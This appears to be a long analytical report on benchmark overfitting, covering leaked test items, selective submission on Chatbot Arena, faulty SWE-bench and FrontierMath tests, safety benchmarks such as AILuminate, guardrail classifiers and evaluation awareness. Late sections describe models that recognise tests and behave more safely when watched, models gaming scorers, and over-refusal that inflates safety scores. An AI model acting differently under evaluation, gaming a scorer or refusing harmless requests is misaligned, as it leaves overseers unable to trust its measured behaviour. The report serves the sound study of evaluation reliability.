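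*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores across 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It focused on the 34 that used plain accuracy, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions. In all but one of the 34, private scores rose almost in step with public ones. The organisers of the remaining competition confirmed that subtle problems had kept its split from being properly random.

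The top 10% of submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effects were typically below 1 point. Larger gaps appeared in competitions where the public or private part of the test set had only 90 to 209 items. Another gap appeared in a competition whose items, about 4,000 in total, came from just seven people, which means that far fewer than 4,000 were independent. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

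They don't rule out overfitting. In many competitions, public and private scores differed more often than their idealised model of chance would predict, especially among the best submissions. With very large test sets, though, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at automated searches for the best model settings and found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of them. Some overfitting therefore seems common, even where it does little harm.

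Kaggle is a favourable case because the private score decides who wins, which gives competitors a reason not to tune their entries to the public score. A developer that advertises its result on a public benchmark has no such reason. ImageNet researchers had none either, yet their models' rankings held up.

### Why the worst case did not happen

The random-guess attack works because the attacker ignores the task and uses every score to decode the answers. Most researchers submit models they hope are better, and they tend to build on a new model only if it clearly beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt point out that a community with this habit is in effect running the Ladder by itself.

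The number of possible answers probably also helped limit overfitting. In a yes-or-no test, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so a wrong answer still leaves 999 possibilities. Theoretical work by Feldman and colleagues supports the idea that more labels make overfitting harder. But CIFAR-10 also showed little overfitting with only ten labels, so a very large number can't have been essential.

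Mania and colleagues offer another explanation, that the models were very alike. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of images. If models with the same accuracy had made errors independently, the figure would have been 62%.

Similarity between models helps because an unusually easy set of test items raises all their scores together. If two equally accurate models take a test of 10,000 items, and one is right and the other wrong on 15% of them, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(0.15/10,000), or 0.39 points. If they differ on 38%, it is 0.62 points. The more alike the models are, the less likely one is to pull far ahead by luck. Testing a hundred nearly identical models is therefore hardly more likely to produce a lucky score than testing one.

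Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within 1 point of the truth. The standard calculation allows about 257,000 models fixed in advance, and accounting for the models' similarity raises this about fourfold. The limit would be about 100 million if all models got the easy images right and made independent errors on the rest, though real models do not fit that assumption exactly. Large limits matter even when far fewer models exist, because the theory of adaptive testing has to count every model that researchers might have built if the scores had been different.

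Similarity stayed high when earlier scores guided the choice of model. In an automated search for better CIFAR-10 model designs, pairs of models matched on about 97.5% of images. Models with the same accuracy but independent errors would have matched on about 94%.

The similarity that makes a second judge model less useful therefore protects a shared test set. Models may agree because they share a design or because some images are hard for every model, and either kind of agreement reduces the role of luck in the scores. A field that deliberately varied its models more might even find that its test sets became unreliable somewhat sooner. But similarity protects only the accuracy of the scores. All 66 models misclassified the same 4.7% of images, so none would have suited an engineer who needed those images classified correctly.

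Similarity can't be the whole explanation either, because Kaggle competitors used a much broader range of methods than ImageNet researchers and also overfitted very little. Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations work together.

### Rankings and thresholds

Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) brings this research together. According to the bookseller Agenda Bookshop, he finds that benchmarks contribute to science mainly by ranking models, not by evaluating each one. The ImageNet replication fits this view, since the models kept their order on new photos even though every model's accuracy fell by more than ten points.

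That is only somewhat reassuring for safety evaluators, because they often compare a score with a threshold, so the score itself matters. If a developer had required 80% accuracy before release, the model that scored highest on the original ImageNet test would have passed with 82.9% but failed on the new test with 72.2%. The developer could have learned from the preserved ranking that no competing model was much better, but not whether this model was accurate enough to release.

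### The conditions that made reuse safe

Researchers have not established how much each condition contributed, so anyone who cites this record to defend a newer benchmark should check whether that benchmark meets all of them.

| Condition | ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle | What to check in a newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Models do not train on the test items | Researchers normally trained on a separate, fixed set | Whether the training data contain the items or close copies |
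| The test is large | Most tests had thousands of items, and the problems were mainly in very small ones | The number of items, and how many are independent of one another |
| Each competitor gets limited feedback | Kaggle restricted how often people could submit | How many versions a developer can score, and whether it sees results for single items |
| Competitors try to improve at the task | There was little sign of attacks on the answers | Whether a developer or its model can gain more easily by gaming the scorer |
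| Models make similar errors | ImageNet models matched on 85% of images | How often models are right or wrong on the same items |
| Someone can check the scores on new items | Kaggle had private scores, and ImageNet's builders had documented their methods | Whether a hidden test set exists, or a specification that others can follow |

The first condition is the hardest to meet for language models, whose training data include large parts of the public internet. Test size is the easiest condition to check. The science test GPQA Diamond has only 198 items. If a developer tried 100 versions of a model on it, each with a true accuracy of 75% and independent errors, the best would score about 83% on average by luck alone. On a test of 10,000 items, it would score about 76%. Real versions of one model would share many errors, which would shrink both gains, but luck would still raise the best score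 much more on the smaller test.

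## Language-model leaderboards: leaked questions, selective submission and faulty tests

The web pages that developers use to train language models often include benchmark questions, their answers and discussions of both. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that GPT-4 could fill in hidden answers from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, 57% of the time, well above chance.

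A leaderboard (a public ranking of models by score) can mislead in several ways. Models may have memorised the questions, developers may train models on the kind of task it contains or publish results for only the best of many variants, and the test may score answers incorrectly. A check that exposes one of these problems can easily miss the others.

### GSM8K and its replication

In 2021, OpenAI researchers published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. By mid-2024, the best models solved more than 95% of them. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a replication with 1,205 new problems, to find out how much of the models' success was memorization.

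People wrote every problem without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to produce a new one that took a similar number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the team threw out any problem on which the solver's answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 also passed a quality check. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers in the new set and GSM8K would be numbers of similar size.

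The researchers who replicated ImageNet accidentally made their new test harder, so it matters whether GSM1k is harder than GSM8K. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both. GSM1k was therefore no harder than GSM8K, and perhaps slightly easier.

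The most affected models scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. On a test of this size, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a drop of a point or two could easily be chance, but a drop of 8 points is well beyond it. Even the overfitted models could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

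The developers of the leading models may have removed leaked problems more carefully, or their models may have become so good at arithmetic that having seen the answers no longer mattered. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

They also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to drop further, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Scores can be inflated without contamination. One of the most overfitted models assigned the text a relatively low probability, but its developers had trained it with feedback on its reasoning steps, which may have leaked information about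 GSM8K's solutions without the problems themselves. Contamination also doesn't always inflate a score, since the Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K problems and hardly dropped at all.

### Newer models and SWE-bench Verified

Those models are now more than two years old. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) provides more recent evidence, from a set of 500 software-repair tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the reference fix, and 15 turns to get another model to reveal those details. The models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model rated how much each response revealed, and for those that revealed the most, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not told the tested model too much.

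All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model recalled or how many points this added to its score. The company first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on the 500-task test, and the best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. If GPT-5.2 solved most of the 31 from memory, recall can raise a score by about as much as half a year of apparent progress, though a change of scaffold had moved GPT-5's score by even more.

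### Training on the test task

GSM1k could expose a model that had memorised GSM8K's problems, but not one trained on thousands of similar problems, because such a model would do well on both tests. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation* (2025) also distinguishes contamination by particular test items from overtraining on a whole task.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, estimated how much such practice is worth. They ran GSM8K and MMLU on 56 base models, which developers had not yet tuned for conversation. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from around then start to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the training data. They then fitted the equation

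A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

where *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* the computing power spent on its main training, *c* the level of log *C* at which models begin to beat chance, *r* the accuracy of guessing, and ε random error. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining gap between them was small and not statistically significant.

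The team also created the gap deliberately. Older models given extra training outscored the same models without it by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. This lead also disappeared when both groups received further training.

Another experiment suggests that practice matters more here than memorised questions. Newer models had no apparent advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks scored by the probability a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. An advantage appeared when the team rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style, although memorising the questions should have helped in either form.

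Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this kind of training as cheating. Newer models are better at multiple-choice exams, and the score measures that correctly. But it misleads readers who take it as a sign that developers have found a better way to train models in general. The training can also change which models appear to be ahead. Rankings on MMLU and GSM8K changed significantly once every model had received the same practice, whereas ImageNet's rankings held when models were tested on a new set of photos.

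This remedy requires extra computing power and enough suitable training data, which may be expensive or unavailable. Evaluators would also find it hard to correct for a developer's practice on proprietary data.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard without fixed questions. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators then find the scores that best explain all the votes, using the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, a model with score *a* beats one with score *b* with probability

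1/(1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of contests, and a lead of 10 points to about 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many variants privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the separate image leaderboard. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

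Choosing the highest score inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose that luck makes each variant's score either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. A single variant's score is right on average. With two variants, the better score is too low only if both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average it is

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5

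points too high. With five variants, it is 9.4 points too high.

Real errors are closer to a bell curve. The highest score among *m* equally good variants is then too high by *k*σ on average, where σ is the standard error of each score and *k* depends on *m*. For 10 variants *k* is about 1.54, and for 27 it is about 2.00. If the variants also differ in true quality, with standard deviation τ, the highest score exceeds the average score by *k*√(τ² + σ²). A fraction σ²/(τ² + σ²) of this gain is luck. The table gives the gain in points when σ is 10.

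| Variants tested | Gain if all are equally good | Gain if τ is also 10 | Part of the second gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 21.8 | 10.9 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 31.8 | 15.9 |

Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for the developer Cohere, also tried this on the Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They simulated larger numbers of variants, but their paper reports the result inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

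Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes come in. It also says that a policy it published in March 2024 allows every developer to test variants, and that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than would be expected by chance.

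Arena's estimate is plausible. The formula above gives a gain of 11 points for 50 equally good variants if the standard error is about 5, which is reasonable for a score based on thousands of votes. But Arena's reply about the identical copies doesn't address the problem, because a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting chance differences.

New votes would correct for luck, but not for the other half of the gain in the last rows of the table. That half arises because a developer with 27 attempts can find a variant that voters really do prefer, whereas a developer with one attempt can't compare variants this way. Arena approves of this because it thinks a benchmark should help developers identify their best models. For users, the benefit depends on whether the variant that wins votes on the Arena is also better at other work.

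Singh and colleagues have some evidence that training on Arena data can raise a model's Arena score without improving its performance on other tasks as much. They trained versions of a model on a fixed amount of data, increasing the share from Arena from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a judge model instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but that doesn't show that training on Arena data would raise both scores by the same amount.

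Developers receive the prompts that visitors send to their models, so a developer with more variants on the site collects more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Arena disputed the paper's figures for open models, putting their share at 40.9% rather than 8.8%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper lists fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models that only have public weights (29.7%), and the two add up to 38.6%.

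If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, Arena planned to label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, which would correct for luck. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every variant's score and limit how many a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Readers could then see how many variants a developer had tested, and developers would have more equal chances.

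### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real repairs to open-source programs. A model receives a bug description and the code from before the repair, and its fix must pass hidden tests. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

OpenAI later re-examined 138 of these tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

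These percentages apply only to the audited tasks. OpenAI had picked tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and unfair tests are a common reason for repeated failure. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass these legitimately, the highest possible score without cheating would be 83.6%, which is 2.7 percentage points above the 80.9% that the best models had reached.

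The true share of faulty tasks could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Its choice of tasks also made reviewers unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, since o3 would usually have passed them.

Strict tests also favor models that have memorized the original fix. A model that has read it can supply the name `get_annotation`, while a model that programs better but hasn't read it will fail. The benchmark could therefore rank the two in the wrong order, even though both took the same test under the same conditions.

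### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, where models seemed to have memorised less. It withdrew this advice after another audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, and a separate group of engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but this estimate leaves out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

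The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If the 200 broken tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 72.6%, so models must have passed some of them. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

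SWE-bench Pro was a poor replacement partly because its designers built it in the same way as the earlier benchmark, using descriptions and tests from the history of real software projects. Programmers often wrote those tests to check one particular fix, after discussions that the description leaves out. Developers who switched benchmarks therefore got new tasks with many of the old faults. The second benchmark, like the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, gave less protection than its users might have expected.

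Mathematics benchmarks have similar faults. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult maths problems, that addressed errors in 42% of them. A wrong reference answer penalises every model that solves the problem correctly.

Designers can also bias a test through their choice of questions. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed. Suppose two models each solve half of a large pool of questions, independently of each other. If the organisers keep only the questions that one model fails, that model will score close to zero and the other about 50%, although the two are equally good.

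A fault in a shared test skews every user's results in the same direction. Such errors can affect safety decisions, because OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks. If the tests are too strict, several developers could underestimate the same ability at once.

### Whether hiding the questions keeps a test useful

A benchmark can also lose its value because the best models all get similar scores. In Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, this is called saturation. They studied 60 text benchmarks and compared the highest score on each, s₁, with the fifth highest, s₅. Their index is

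S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE,

and SE is the standard error of the difference. The index approaches 1 as the top scores converge. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which Akhtar and colleagues count as saturated.

That number depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of test items with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the highest score is 90% and the fifth highest is 88% on a test with 10,000 items. The index is calculated as if there were only 100 items and comes to 0.82, so the benchmark counts as saturated. With all 10,000 items, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors and the index is practically zero. When they used the full number of items, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category (there are five).

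They found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test items, and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had saturated, that would have been only weak evidence that secrecy helps, since there would be a 7% chance of that result if private benchmarks saturated as often as the whole group.

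Benchmark age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend on its own was not statistically significant. Larger tests stayed useful for longer, and tests assembled by experts apparently did too.

Saturation is also a different problem from contamination. If models learn to solve every problem of a certain kind, their scores will converge near 100% whether or not the questions are secret. Secrecy could stop leaked questions from inflating the scores, but it would not help anyone rank the models. A saturated test might still be useful to a developer who only needs to know whether a model can do a dangerous task.

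### Matching the check to the fault

An evaluator who doubts a score on a shared benchmark has to choose a check that suits the likely fault, because even a careful check can miss other faults.

| Possible fault | A check that can expose it | A check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | New items of the same kind and difficulty | Another run on the old items |
| Practice on the task | The same extra training for every model | New items in the same format |
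| Best of many variants | New votes or items for the chosen variant, and a count of all variants | More analysis of the votes that decided the choice |
| Errors in the test | Expert review of both passed and failed items | Agreement between laboratories that use the test |

Some of these checks are easier when a test is widely shared. OpenAI could probe three developers' models for the same leaked fixes because all three were tested on the same public tasks, and Singh and colleagues could study private testing because outsiders could see the Arena's contests. But none of these studies audited developers' internal tests in the same way, so the high error rates in SWE-bench and FrontierMath do not show that shared tests contain more mistakes than private ones. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same reviewers to check a sample of both.

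## Overfitting to shared safety benchmarks

Most research on overfitting concerns capability tests, where developers compete for the highest score. A model usually passes a safety test if its rate of harmful behaviour is low enough. This difference affects how much a developer gains by tuning a model to a known test, and how misleading the tuned score can be.

### Pass marks and rare failures

AILuminate, the MLCommons test of chat safety, grades models using both a fixed standard and a comparison with other models. It sends a model 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, and converts the share of harmful answers into one of five grades (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). The top grade, Excellent, allows at most 0.1% harmful answers, or 12 in total. The other four grades depend on how the model compares with the best small open models.

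When a benchmark ranks models, developers always have some reason to tune for it, because every extra point helps. With a pass mark, the incentive is strongest just short of the mark and disappears beyond it. A model with a true rate of 0.15% would give about 18 harmful answers on average, so its developer would need to fix only six to pass. If the prompts were public, fixing those six would be far easier than making the model safer in general. The model would also pass by luck about 9% of the time without any changes, and a developer who could submit ten independent versions would have a 62% chance of at least one pass. MLCommons limits repeated attempts by not running the official test on demand.

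When failures are rare, a little overfitting can badly distort a safety score. If overfitting lowers the measured rate of harmful answers from 1.1% to 0.1%, the test understates the danger elevenfold, while a one-point rise in a maths score, from 75% to 76%, would mislead few readers. The small effect of overfitting on ImageNet scores, less than four percentage points, is therefore little reassurance for safety benchmarks, because four points is 40 times AILuminate's limit for the top grade.

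Developers also have an incentive to start with the failures that are easiest to fix, because AILuminate's overall grade counts all harmful answers equally. Legal or medical advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct. For example, a model that omits the disclaimer 40 times and helps with weapons of mass destruction ten times could have an overall failure rate of 0.42%. Training it to add disclaimers would lower the rate to 0.08% and earn it an Excellent grade, even if it still gave all ten weapons answers. The separate grade for weapons would expose the problem, since ten failures in 1,000 is 1%. MLCommons also discourages techniques that raise scores without a matching gain in safety, and can exclude developers who use them.

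In tests of dangerous capabilities, leaked answers cause false alarms because they make a model look more capable than it is. A scorer that accepts failed attempts has the same effect. A developer who wanted a misleading pass would be more likely to get one by using a weak scaffold, which makes the model look less capable.

### Adaptive attackers and the cost of a false pass

Unlike maths problems, attacks change after a model learns to handle them. In a preliminary study for AILuminate, the French company PRISM Eval used an automated tool to refine attack prompts, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. AILuminate's own prompts represent naive users and users with a basic understanding of safeguards. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapted attacks to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of harmful answers.

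A developer can train a model to refuse a benchmark's known prompts and others like them. Ordinary users will seldom use a wording that the training missed, so the benchmark score may still be roughly right for them. Attackers search for those wordings, and they can study a public benchmark to learn what developers have probably covered.

A false pass can also cost far more than a false fail. If it costs *L* times as much, an evaluator should approve a model only when the probability that it is dangerous is below

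1/(1 + L).

For *L* = 20, the limit is 4.8%. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test passes 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. A model that passes has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If tuning lets half of the dangerous models pass, that chance rises to 5.5%, which is above the limit, so a pass no longer justifies approval.

A false fail delays a developer's product, while other people bear much of the harm from a false pass, so developers have more reason to tune their models to the benchmark than the public would like. Evaluators can respond by marking more strictly. MLCommons designed the judge models for its AILuminate benchmark to let as few harmful answers through as possible, and accepted that they would wrongly flag many safe ones. But a model can score better under strict marking by refusing more often. AILuminate's prompts are all designed to elicit harmful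 answers, so a model that also refuses harmless requests loses no points.

### Ten safety classifiers on new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten safety classifiers of the kind companies use to block harmful requests before they reach a chatbot. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suggests that high benchmark scores may reflect overfitting or contamination.

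For some of the classifiers, the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set explains the drop more simply than overfitting does. About 38.5% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 6.9% of the new ones. A classifier that let every prompt through would therefore lose 31.6 points without having overfitted.

These shares had to be reconstructed because the rows in the paper's table of prompt sources add up to 1,545, not the stated total of 1,445. The counts by prompt type do match the stated total, so the source table probably includes 100 harmless prompts that Young did not use. Combining the counts by type with the published accuracies gives each classifier's approximate accuracy on harmful prompts alone. These estimates are ranges because the paper doesn't report how each classifier handled the ten harmless new prompts.

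| Classifier | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains above 50 points, so the mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains little of it. The same mix explains nearly all of the 26-point drop for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, which catches roughly a fifth of harmful prompts whether they are old or new. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which seemed to generalise best, catches about half of both the old and the new ones. It also answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of cases.

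The new prompts were probably harder too. Many of the public ones ask openly for something harmful, such as a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. Young's prompts often present the request as academic research or corporate security testing. Across all the classifiers, 96.8% of verdicts on the business-framed prompts were wrong. Classifiers from several organisations failed on the same prompts, which suggests the prompts were hard, but the classifiers may also have trained on the same public collections.

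Some of the labels are also debatable. In two of the published examples, a customer asks a shop for a late refund, in one case because their grandmother has died. A classifier built to catch violence and serious crime could reasonably flag neither.

Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour attack styles expected to succeed, and that the drop could come from a change of style or limited ability rather than memorisation. Companies that use Qwen3Guard have good reason to test it on disguised requests, whatever the cause. But the 57-point drop is not an estimate of overfitting, because nobody knows how Qwen3Guard would have scored on the new prompts if it had never seen the public ones.

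### New prompts written to the old specification

To isolate overfitting, researchers need prompts that are new to the models but otherwise match the old ones, as GSM1k's problems did for arithmetic. AILuminate already has two matching sets, a practice test for developers and a hidden official test. MLCommons obtained more than twice as many prompts as it needed and randomly drew 12,000 for each test.

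A model that nobody has tuned to either set should therefore score about the same on both. If a model does clearly better on the practice set, the likely cause is tuning. For a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, the standard error of the difference is 0.13 percentage points, so a gap of more than about 0.25 points is unlikely to arise by chance. Results on Young's 145 new prompts had a margin of error of 8.2 points.

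The 2025 paper gives no scores for either set, and MLCommons does not seem to have published the comparison since. MLCommons does keep reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official test to check for overfitting.

Even if a model scored the same on both prompt sets, it could still be overfitted. The same three main suppliers wrote both sets and were allowed to produce variants of a single seed prompt, so similar prompts may appear in both. A developer who tuned a model to the suppliers' style would raise both scores, as would one who exploited a weakness in the judge models, which grade both sets. MLCommons could check for tuning to the suppliers' style by having a new supplier write prompts to the same specification, and for exploitation of the judge models by having people grade a sample of the answers.

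The closest thing to a published replication of a safety benchmark is *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which updates AIR-BENCH 2024, a test based on government and company policies. Its developers tested 14 models on English prompts from both versions and scored the responses with the same judge model. Scores, which range from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal), averaged 0.06 lower on the new prompts. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, dropping from fourth place to ninth, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49. The ranking was less stable than in the ImageNet replication.

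But *AIR-BENCH Live* uses a new method to generate prompts that are meant to be more realistic and more effective, and half of those in the comparison begin with an appeal to authority. The drop in scores could therefore reflect harder prompts as well as overfitting, as could the drop in Young's results. Llama 3 8B provides a rough check. Meta released it in April 2024, before AIR-BENCH 2024 came out, so it could not have tuned the model to that benchmark. The model's score still fell by 0.09, more than the average, which suggests that harder prompts account for much of the drop. Overfitting could still account for part of the larger drops in other models.

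GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions. On the new prompts, this was entirely because their developers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Evaluators would need to add harmless prompts on the same subjects to find out whether those filters are accurate or block too much.

*Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment* (2026) rewrote items from an agent-safety benchmark in three ways and tested six models on them. The rewritten items exposed mistakes that the originals had not. Items with a hidden risk were the most consistently difficult. Items that invited the model to take a shortcut made some models too cautious and misled others with cues such as urgency. Because the paper changed the items deliberately, its results show where the models are weak but can't measure overfitting to the original benchmark.

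### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can also lead to a misleading pass. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 2% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the test items, the measured rate will be 0.2%. A replication might not reveal the problem, because new items written to the same specification would look just as much like a test. For example, AILuminate's practice and official prompts could produce the same rate of harmful responses, and that rate could be a tenth of the true one.

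*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises early evidence that models can recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025) systematically studied how models distinguish tests from real use. Another group found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify alignment tests and often their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are better at detecting tests, so the problem may grow as developers build bigger models.

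*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines whether six models internally distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate the two. Given one randomly chosen prompt of each kind, the probe would rank the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but the models may not act on it. The probe could also be responding to differences in topic or wording.

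Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported evaluation awareness in their models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that the developers' reports use different measures, some based on internal representations and others on outputs or behaviour. The published figures therefore don't show which developer's models recognise tests most often. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Opus 4.7 did in the Irregular incidents.

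A model can tell that it is being tested without recognising the particular benchmark. It may notice an implausibly convenient set-up or an invented company, which a private test can contain just as easily as a public one. To recognise a specific benchmark, a model needs earlier exposure to its items, its template or discussions of it. The more evaluators use a benchmark, the more of this material is likely to reach training data, and some of it may explain what counts as a pass. Sharing a benchmark therefore probably helps models recognise it, but has much less effect on whether they can tell that they are being tested.

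There is less evidence for that second effect. OpenAI found that three models could reproduce material from SWE-bench Verified, which shows that models can retain a specific benchmark. But OpenAI was studying memorised solutions, not whether models behave more safely when they recognise a benchmark.

Test recognition can also be a common-cause failure, because one shared feature can reveal several tests to a model at once. If a model has an independent 30% chance of recognising each of five tests, it will recognise all five 0.24% of the time. If the tests share a template, so that the model recognises either all of them or none, the chance is 30%.

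An evaluator could separate the two kinds of recognition by comparing a model's behaviour on three sets of requests: the benchmark's own items, new items in the same format, and the same new requests placed in material from real use. More harmful answers on the second set than on the first would suggest that the model had either memorised the right responses to the original items or recognised those items as a test. A further rise on the third set would suggest that it had recognised the format as a test. The comparison works only if the sets are equally difficult, which is hard to arrange because context can change what a request means.

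### Dangers that few safety benchmarks cover

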